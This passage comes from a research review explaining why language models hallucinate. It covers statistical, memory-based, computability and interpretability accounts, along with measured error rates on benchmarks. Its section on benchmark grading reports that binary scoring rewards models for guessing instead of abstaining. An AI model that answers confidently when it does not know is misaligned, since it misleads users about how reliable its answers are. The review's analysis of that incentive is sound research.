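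hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

They suggest that perhaps half of all lunch reports appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the lunch reports it generated. The last term of the bound is 0.7% with a million documents, and the second-to-last term is 0.03% with a million falsehoods for every fact. Birthdays, however, have only 364 falsehoods per fact, which raises the second-to-last term to 300/364, or 82%. The bound is then uninformative if the singleton share is 82% or less. The later theorem does cover the birthday example.

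No general proof could raise the lower bound much above the singleton share. Kalai and Vempala show this with an algorithm that memorises the training facts, then generates a random unseen factoid with probability equal to the singleton share and a random memorised fact otherwise. The algorithm is not useful as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is at most the singleton share.

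The theorem also distinguishes between kinds of falsehood that people often group together. Published articles usually appear in many places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers' reference lists, so few of them are singletons. Invented citations therefore need another explanation, such as limits on what a model can store. Wrong arithmetic also needs another explanation.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, and on language models that learned from examples in their prompts. They report that the results support the theorem. Researchers control the source of the facts in these settings, but for a commercial model, Kalai and Vempala concede that miscalibration over statements may be intractable to compute.

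### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues start by observing that a model generating only valid statements must in effect be able to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones. Anything that makes them hard to distinguish therefore also makes it hard to generate only valid ones.

They divide the plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training distribution p contains only valid texts, and the base model has its own distribution p̂. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The base model can take this test if its probabilities serve as verdicts: a text counts as valid if p̂ gives it more than 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The result is

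err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it misjudges.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is usually small.
- δ is the calibration gap |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts above the threshold. (It has nothing to do with the failure probability δ in the generalisation bounds.)

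The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification in turn. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The valid texts below the threshold have total probability b under p, so they add b/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model must give the region below the threshold a probability of at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this falls on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. At least b − δ − |V|/|E| therefore falls on errors. Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

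A version with prompts applies the same reasoning to the answers to each question. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions, and a model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all the correct dates and err_iiv is 1/2. The valid answers are the correct date and "I don't know", so the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

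Pretraining tends to make δ small. If we multiply the model's probabilities for all the texts in A by a factor s and rescale the full distribution to sum to 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is p̂(A) − p(A), whose magnitude is δ. If δ is not zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, which is an easy improvement for training to make. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. But the plots cover multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to choose among four letters.

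The reduction also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", it makes the same prediction for both, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate here is at least one half. They similarly attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the letters in DEEPSEEK to a poor model for the task. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts them reliably.

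### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The training data are N examples, each a question with either its answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model with

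err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is, with the same probability, at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N when every question has |E| wrong answers.

Suppose that 20% of the training examples are singletons, that each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and that δ is 0:

| Training examples | Lower bound for any algorithm | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
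|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −222% (vacuous) | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The lower bound is positive only with more than about 327,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, part of its weakness is unavoidable, because the standard inequality for Turing's estimate places the missing mass only within 19 percentage points of 20%. But the correction term subtracts 242 points, so most of the weakness comes from the proof being loose. At the scale of web text, this looseness hardly matters and the two bounds are nearly equal.

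Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is a little loose, because the singleton rate, sr, is a share of training examples, not of people. If a million mentions of birthdays cover 200,000 people who appear once and 100,000 famous people who appear eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, but two-thirds of the people are singletons. The error rate also applies to questions drawn in the same proportions as in the training text, so users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors.

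### Innovation in place of calibration

The bounds subtract miscalibration, so they leave open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study this question in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate, g(U), as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data.

One direction is immediate. All the training statements are true, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating. For the converse, let K be the largest number of facts the source could contain. Under regularity, each unseen statement has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true. From this Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − η,

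hallucination rate ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(η|U|)).

If unseen statements outnumber possible facts by a million to one and η is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, and almost every innovation is a hallucination. Calibration does not appear in the formula, so an uncalibrated model can still hallucinate. In this framework, a model is safe from hallucinating only if it never goes beyond its training data.

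They also prove a bound that holds with the higher probability 1 − K/|U|, by an argument they call "scatter or spike". If the model scatters its innovation so that no unseen statement gets more than g(U)/(K + 1), the true statements, of which there are at most K, get at most K·g(U)/(K + 1) in total, and at least g(U)/(K + 1) falls on false ones. If it instead puts a spike of more than g(U)/(K + 1) on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false. For a source with a million facts, however, the bound guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about a millionth of the innovation rate. The same factor of K + 1 enters when they convert innovation back into missing mass, so Kalai and Vempala's bound is more useful for estimating rates where its assumptions hold.

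Das and Srivastava repeated Miao and Kearns's experiment with 10,000 invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. N-gram models trained on a sample had exactly equal innovation and hallucination rates, as expected when the details are random. They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a person and four language models whether each output could be a review. The failure rate closely tracked the innovation rate. This second test relates only loosely to hallucination, because an output that doesn't read like a review is incoherent but not necessarily false. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds in modern language models.

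### Testing the assumptions

In Kalai and Vempala's basic setup, a statement is true if the source could produce it and false otherwise. Das and Srivastava point out that a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A correct inference would then count as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this problem with their own example, since anyone who reads about the tuna sandwich can infer the broader fact that Wilkins has been a customer of Salumeria. For this reason, they restrict the theorem to arbitrary facts, and they say that a separate definition of truth would complicate the notation without changing the results.

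The restriction matters more for innovation. Modern models rarely repeat a training document word for word, so by a literal count nearly everything they write is an innovation, including accurate paraphrases. Das and Srivastava also tried a semantic version that ignores outputs very similar to a training statement. It gave similar results on the reviews, but it can miss a false statement that differs from a true training statement only in a small detail, such as a date.

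Regularity is the assumption most likely to fail. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave wrong titles and years. But every title was in the right field, machine learning or algorithms, and GPT-4o also named the right university. The models had clearly not treated all unseen titles as equally likely. Kalai and Vempala allow for such patterns with a factor r, the maximum ratio of an unseen statement's chance of being true to the average chance. This factor multiplies the third term of their bound, so with a million falsehoods per fact, an r of 1,000 raises that term from 0.03% to 30%, which makes the bound vacuous for a singleton share of 20%. A model that learns real patterns may also hallucinate less. The theory is therefore strongest for details such as exact dates, which are hard to predict from the rest of the text.

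A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors. It still fails Is-It-Valid on every correct date, so 2·err_iiv is 1. But its calibration gap δ is also 1, because the training text always gives a date, and the bound falls to about −0.5%. The theorem therefore shows that a model that avoids errors on such questions cannot match the training text, not that every language model must hallucinate.

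Public accounts often omit this condition. Xing's *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* calls hallucinations "mathematically inevitable". OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues lists this as a common misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain. Vempala, a co-author of that work, has since also called hallucinations inevitable, though on the grounds that models are calibrated to a limited dataset. The disagreement is mostly about whether the speaker means a base model or a finished assistant.

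### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training ought to teach models to abstain when that option is available, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is right with probability q earns q points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing never has the lower expected score. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

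Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question's instructions. Answering is then worth more than abstaining when

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.)

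The ranking of OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA depends on the grading. If only right answers count, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22 per 100 questions. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The two models tie at a penalty of 2/49 of a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, and any higher threshold puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. Neither model was told about a penalty, and either might have abstained more often if it had been.

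Some school examinations have long penalised wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did, and researchers have built hallucination tests that do the same. Kalai and colleagues also want tests to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can do well at every threshold by answering only when it is confident enough. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious the graders want the model to be. They also want penalties added to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few specialised tests cannot outweigh many popular ones that reward guessing.

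This incentive argument proves which behaviour earns the most points, but it does not measure how strongly benchmark scores influence post-training or how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. Vempala described the work by Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical" in a talk. New scoring also would not help a model that misjudges its own confidence. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever a search finds nothing.

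### Adoption and objections

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The change seems to have made limited progress since then. In November 2026, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* reported that the journal *Nature* had published a later version of the work, which calls the proposal "open rubrics". Vempala told the university that the problem was still "industry-wide". Separate reporting of errors has progressed further. OpenAI published abstention and error rates for its two models, and Live in the Future, a technology site, describes a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that lists a hallucination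 rate beside accuracy. This makes guessing visible, but a model can still top the accuracy ranking by guessing.

Xing objects mainly on commercial grounds, arguing that users want confident answers to any question and would abandon a chatbot that often declined to give one. Xing adds that checking whether a model is certain enough takes more computing than answering, and that cheaper hardware would not remove the difference. On this view, hallucination will persist until the business incentives change.

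None of this contradicts the mathematics, and Kalai and colleagues agree that the obstacle is partly social, since the people who run influential leaderboards would have to adopt the new scoring. The objection is strongest against a single strict threshold. A developer could instead state a threshold of 20% for a trivia game and 90% for medical questions, and use the same model for both. Users would still lose some answers, since gpt-5-thinking-mini had a lower error rate but declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions.

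## Hallucination from limited memory and limits of computation

In the statistical account, errors on arbitrary facts come from gaps in the training text. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask whether errors would remain without those gaps. In their idealised setting, the training data are perfect and any statement absent from them counts as false. A model could then avoid hallucination by memorising the facts and rejecting everything else, and it fails to do so only because its memory is limited.

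### Facts as keys in a filter

The setting is a universe of u plausible statements, such as every pairing of a name with a birthday, in which a random n are facts and the rest are non-facts. Training turns the list of facts into a memory state W, which for a neural network is its weights. Given any statement, the model uses W to compute its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the statement is a fact. The memory budget is the number of bits of information that W contains about which statements are facts.

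Computer scientists call this task membership testing. A common tool for it is the Bloom filter, an array of bits that all start at 0. To store a key, a program runs it through several hash functions, which convert it into effectively random positions in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an item, the program checks whether all the item's positions hold a 1. Every stored key passes, but so do a few other items, because the stored keys happen to have set all of those items' bits. The share of non-keys that pass is the false-positive rate ε.

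A counting argument shows how little memory such a filter can use. Imagine a long numbered list of random filters, each of which accepts any given statement with probability ε. A filter accepts all n facts with probability εⁿ, so a program must look through about (1/ε)ⁿ filters to find one that does. It then has to store only that filter's number, which takes

n log₂(1/ε) bits.

For a false-positive rate of 1%, this is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per fact, and each further bit halves the rate. When facts are a tiny share of the universe, no filter that accepts every fact can achieve a given rate with fewer bits. Bloom's design uses about 44% more. An exact list of 10,000 facts among the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per fact, and this number keeps growing with the universe.

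To cover scores between 0 and 1, Guo and Li use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ [ P(x)/Q(x) ].

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if P gives some probability to a value that Q never produces. Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and μ_N the distribution of its scores on non-facts. Their rate-distortion theorem, a type of result that relates memory to error, states that as facts become a vanishing share of the universe,

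least memory per fact = min KL(μ_K‖μ_N),

where the minimum is over all pairs of distributions that meet the required error levels. In the Bloom-filter case, facts always score 1 and non-facts score 1 with probability ε, so the sum has a single term, 1 × log₂(1/ε), as before.

The formula also gives the value of forgetting. A filter that may reject 10% of the facts needs

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits per fact

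for a false-positive rate of 1%, a saving of about one bit. Reducing the false-positive rate to zero in an unlimited universe would take infinite memory, unless the filter rejected every fact as well.

### Why confident error beats general doubt

Training with log-loss does not favour a model that is unsure about everything, even when the model is short of memory. For a statement with score x, the loss is −ln x if the statement is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is not.

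The KL divergence depends only on how much non-fact probability lies at scores that facts also receive. Giving a non-fact an intermediate score that no fact receives adds to the loss without saving any memory, so the optimal model scores it 0 instead. Guo and Li prove that all facts should receive the same score, x\*. In the optimal solution, a share q\* of non-facts also scores x\*, and the rest score 0. This takes log₂(1/q\*) bits of memory per fact.

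Suppose a model has 2 bits per fact, which makes q\* a quarter, and training gives facts and non-facts equal weight. The lowest loss then comes from x\* = 0.8:

| Strategy | Memory per fact | Scores on facts | Scores on non-facts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 2 bits | All 0.8 | 25% at 0.8, the rest at 0 | 0.63 |
| Forgetting half the facts | 2 bits | Half at 0.97, half at 0.34 | 1.6% at 0.97, the rest at 0.34 | 1.02 |
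| General doubt | None | All 0.5 | All 0.5 | 1.39 |

The model that forgets some facts accepts far fewer non-facts, but it must assign every statement it rejects some probability of being true, since any of them may be a forgotten fact. This raises the loss more than the confident errors do. A threshold on the score can't remove the confident errors, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts the quarter of non-facts that have the same score.

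Limited memory makes some falsehoods indistinguishable from facts, but they receive high confidence only if training gives the facts enough weight. If a fact counts λ times as much as a non-fact, the best shared score is λ/(λ + q\*). When q\* is ¼, this is 0.94 for λ = 4 but only 0.5 for λ = ¼. Real non-facts vastly outnumber facts, so a model trained on both in their true proportions would give them a shared score near 0.

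### Random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the three networks had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters. At each training step, a network received all the facts and an equal number of new random strings, and learned to tell them apart. Most of 200,000 other strings scored near 0, but a clear tail scored as high as the facts. The KL divergence between the two measured score distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the networks achieved. Giving the facts more weight improved recall but sharply increased hallucination and reduced the information stored per fact. With a low weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out, which the theory does not predict.

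In experiments that varied how common facts were, the network came closest to the minimum memory when facts were rare. When facts made up 0.3% of the universe, the network stored 1.81 bits per fact, about 12% more than the minimum of 1.61. (With 1.61 bits per fact, an ideal model would give about a third of non-facts the same score as the facts.) When facts made up 30% of the universe, the network used 40% more than the minimum.

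A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its weights and trained a small add-on of 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. One task was to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. The other was to recognise 10,000 real ISBNs (book identifiers) among false ones that had realistic opening digits and valid check digits. In all twelve runs, the KL divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. The model learned faster than one trained from scratch, but real ISBNs took no less memory to store than random numbers. In one ISBN run, the add-on stored about 3.4 bits per fact, and even an ideal filter of that size would accept about 9% of false ISBNs.

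These results fit the theory closely, but the networks judged statements instead of writing them. They also had deliberately small memories, unlike large language models. Storing the birthday of a person whose name is given takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays fit in about one megabyte. At the 2 bits per parameter that Guo and Li measured in their small networks, this would take 4.3 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model.

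They answer that the memory available for arbitrary facts is much smaller than the parameter count suggests. General patterns such as grammar reduce the training loss on many tokens, so training stores them first and leaves the remaining memory for rare facts. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 synthetic profiles of people. A model with 253 million parameters, or over 600 parameters per profile, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters invented almost all such answers. This supports the claim that memory for facts is limited, but it also means that nobody can calculate the limit from a model's size, and the theorem gives no hallucination rate for a model without that limit.

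*The Cost of Compression* (2026) combines limited memory and missing facts in a single bound on question-answering errors, and describes compression as a separate mechanism, not a complete theory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also treats the statistical and memory-based accounts as complementary. The statistical account predicts that more parameters will not supply a fact that was missing from the training text, while the memory-based account predicts that a fact that appeared but did not fit in memory should become available in a larger model or after further training on it.

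### Two meanings of "inevitable"

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean that every model makes some error on some input, or that every model makes errors at a substantial rate in use. The first claim is much weaker, because it would be true even if every model were wrong only once in a trillion answers, a rate few users would ever notice.

The memory theorem gives an error rate for non-facts picked uniformly at random, but users do not pick their questions that way. The rate also falls quickly as memory grows. With 10 bits per fact, an ideal filter accepts about one non-fact in a thousand, and with 20 bits about one in a million. Errors are therefore inevitable with a fixed amount of memory, but engineers can make them rare by adding memory or letting the model look facts up.

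### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use diagonalisation, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. They define truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for every input, and they define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

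List all the models in question, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now define f so that

f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i.

Model h₀ is wrong about s₀, h₁ is wrong about s₁, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one input. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the outputs of h₀ through hᵢ, then h_k is wrong about s_k and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors. The proof works for any architecture, training data or prompting method, as long as a computer can run the model.

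"Inevitable" in the title means only that each model makes some error on some input, and the proof gets that error by constructing f to contradict the models. It does not show that the truth about birthdays or court cases is such a function. There are real questions that no model can always answer correctly, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, but few people ask a chatbot about them. The definition also counts "I don't know" as an error unless f happens to give that output. And the first k inputs, on which h_k may be entirely correct, could include everything that anyone will ever type.

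Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but reply that an infinite set of inputs can have almost no probability. For example, if the first input on a list has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the infinitely many inputs after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million.

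They then prove that, for any definition of the truth and any distribution of questions, some training method makes the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough correct training data. Their method memorises every question and answer in the training data, and returns an empty string for a question it has not seen. With enough data, it has stored nearly every question that comes up.

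Suzuki and colleagues' formula for how much data is enough gives more than 10³⁰ examples for questions of up to 20 characters in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. They also show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language or truth. They offer the memoriser as a counterexample to the idea that computability forces a noticeable error rate, not as a practical system. They conclude that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. That seems right, but it should not reassure engineers much, because their data and memory are finite.

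### Avoiding falsehood or covering the language

Another line of work examines whether a model can produce only valid statements and still be able to produce all of them. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game in which an adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether its output is valid, meaning that it belongs to the chosen language. The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs are valid.

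Suppose the candidate languages are all the arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, extending in one direction or both. The adversary has revealed every number from −5 to 100. The language might be all whole numbers from −5 upwards, or all whole numbers. An algorithm that always names the next larger number, starting with 101, is right in either case. But an algorithm that tries to cover the whole language has to decide whether to include −6 and the numbers below it. If it includes them, it may be producing falsehoods, and if it leaves them out, it may be omitting half the language. The adversary can prolong this uncertainty forever by revealing −6, then −7, and so on.

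Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can succeed at the game for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in this setting. However, their algorithm sacrifices breadth to avoid it, since its output may come from an ever smaller part of the language.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that some such trade-off is unavoidable. It replaces the adversary's examples with random ones and requires the set of strings that the model can produce to become exactly the set of valid unseen strings. For most interesting collections of languages, no model that generates text token by token can achieve this, even with tools such as a code interpreter. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* also finds that the trade-off is inherent in the original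 game. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also show that allowing a model to omit finitely many valid strings does not help if the set of strings it can produce must eventually stop changing. Their follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), works out which other notions of breadth are achievable.

By the strict standard used here, a model hallucinates if it gives any probability to even one invalid string. Ordinary language models give every string at least a tiny probability, so they fail no matter how well they are trained. The theorem therefore concerns whether errors are possible, not how often they occur.

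The demand for complete breadth is equally strict. When it is relaxed, Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that, for every countable list of languages, eventually makes no errors and still covers at least half of the target language, as Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary's examples may use up the other half. For every error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues also construct a collection of languages that no algorithm can generate with a lower rate. But these collections are all uncountable, and computer programs can define only countably many languages, so the result does not imply a minimum error rate for realistic candidates.

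*Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) notes that the wait for a generator's last mistake can be infeasibly long, and favours counting mistakes instead. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold give an algorithm that makes at most ⌈log₂ s⌉ mistakes with s candidate languages, or at most 20 with a million candidates.

Showing the model examples of invalid strings also removes the conflict between validity and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with such examples, a model can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list of languages. In the arithmetic example, confirming that −6 is not in the language is enough. They take this result as theoretical support for using human feedback in post-training.

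### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks at how a model combines its knowledge and not at how it learns. The parts of a network appear as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. Karpowicz wants the process to have four properties:

- Each part reports what it knows truthfully.
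- The combined answer has no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- Every part with relevant knowledge contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

The first theorem shows that the four cannot all hold when all the parts compete to assert the same fact. It rests on a result from mechanism design, the study of rules that give self-interested participants a reason to be honest. The second theorem treats the parts as forecasters. Suppose that two parts give the token that comes next probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average forecast is 0.5, which has a log-loss of 0.69, whereas the average of their separate losses is 1.20. Karpowicz interprets such a gap as confidence that the parts did not supply. The gap disappears when the parts give that token the same probability. But the same inequality explains why averaging forecasts often helps, so a gap is not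 in itself a sign of error.

A third theorem shows a similar gap in how a transformer adds up internal contributions. This gap is always positive, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, even though that choice doesn't affect the output.

"Inevitable" therefore has a special meaning here, because Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer. Karpowicz says the theorems do not prove that outputs are false or that every query must fail. They also give no error rate. In one of the paper's examples, a model's information shows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. An answer that reports exactly this is truthful and uses all the model's information. Karpowicz's only objection is that users may find it unsatisfying, which is a much less serious problem than being false. Karpowicz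 leaves it to later experiments to test whether the confidence gap predicts false answers in real models.

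## Evidence from inside models and from measured error rates

In the statistical theory, hallucination comes from facts missing from the training text. In the memory theory, it comes from facts that did not fit in the model, and according to the incentive argument, it persists because grading rewards guesses. None of these explanations describes the computation inside a trained model. Researchers have now found parts of that computation that affect whether a model answers or abstains. Benchmark designers have also begun to count wrong answers separately from abstentions, so the theories can be compared with measured error rates.

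### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. They broke the model's internal activity into patterns called features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a famous name. They then estimated how strongly each feature influences the others.

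The model answers correctly when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name Lindsey and colleagues made up. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. To test whether these features cause the behaviour, the researchers switched on the known-entity features during the Batkin question, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

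This suggests that some hallucinations arise because a name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The wrong dissertation titles that three chatbots gave for Adam Kalai may have the same cause, but confirming that would require a similar examination of those models' internals.

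The finding covers short factual questions in one fairly small commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit also affects only whether the model answers, not the answer's accuracy.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, an openly available Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large set. Some directions were active when the model could recall facts about an athlete or film, and others were active when it could not.

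They then steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activity:

a′ = a + αd,

where a is the list of activity values at one layer, d is the direction and α sets the strength. Steering one way made the model refuse questions about entities it could recall. Steering the other way made it invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. Part of the effect comes from disrupting attention heads, the components that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer.

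The autoencoders learned these directions from the base model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training reused a mechanism built during pretraining. This fits well with the two-stage account by Kalai and colleagues. A base model may carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar, but training it to imitate text does little to make it write "I don't know". Post-training can connect that signal to abstention. A model that cannot identify the right date out of 365 may therefore still have the information it needs to abstain.

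The signal tracks familiarity rather than truth. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extended the work to Arabic, where the same model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering also worked on this false claim. A familiarity signal would also miss widespread misconceptions, since their subjects are usually well known.

### The search for hallucination neurons

Other researchers have made a stronger claim, that a small set of individual neurons both reveals hallucination and helps to cause it. To find these "H-neurons", they record the activity xⱼ of each neuron while a model answers questions. They then fit a probe, a simple classifier that uses the weighted sum Σ wⱼxⱼ to predict whether the answer is wrong, by minimising

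prediction loss + λ Σ |wⱼ|.

The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the neurons that keep a nonzero weight are the candidates. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with two sets of general questions and one of biomedical questions. Detection worked in both models on all three datasets, but other neurons would also have worked.

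The procedure can mislead when neurons are correlated. For example, if two neurons always have the same activity, the weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) give the same predictions and the same penalty. The fit may keep either neuron, so being dropped doesn't show that a neuron is less important. Large networks contain many correlated neurons, so a probe can be a good detector without locating a cause.

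*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the useful neurons differ from one field of knowledge to another, with the most distinct set in a task about spotting vulnerabilities in code. One explanation it suggests is that these neurons store each field's facts and fail when retrieval fails. Another is that law, science and code use different reasoning circuits, any of which can malfunction. The first explanation would fit the memory theory, and the second would fit errors such as miscounted letters. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, but they make a single centre of hallucination look unlikely.

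### What a hallucination rate measures

Work on circuits has not produced error rates. The most useful public ones come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer from memory, without search. The benchmark reports

accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

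The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A rate of 86% means that, of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 86% instead of abstaining or answering in part. The share of all questions that it gets wrong is

wrong share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

In this formula, 1 − accuracy mostly reflects missing knowledge, and the hallucination rate mostly reflects how readily the model guesses. The theories also treat missing knowledge and guessing separately.

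The table below applies the formula to figures from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* for the original benchmark, and to figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for a revised version, as they stood in November 2026. For the last two models, some entries are calculated from the net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
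|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 47% | 19% | 34% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
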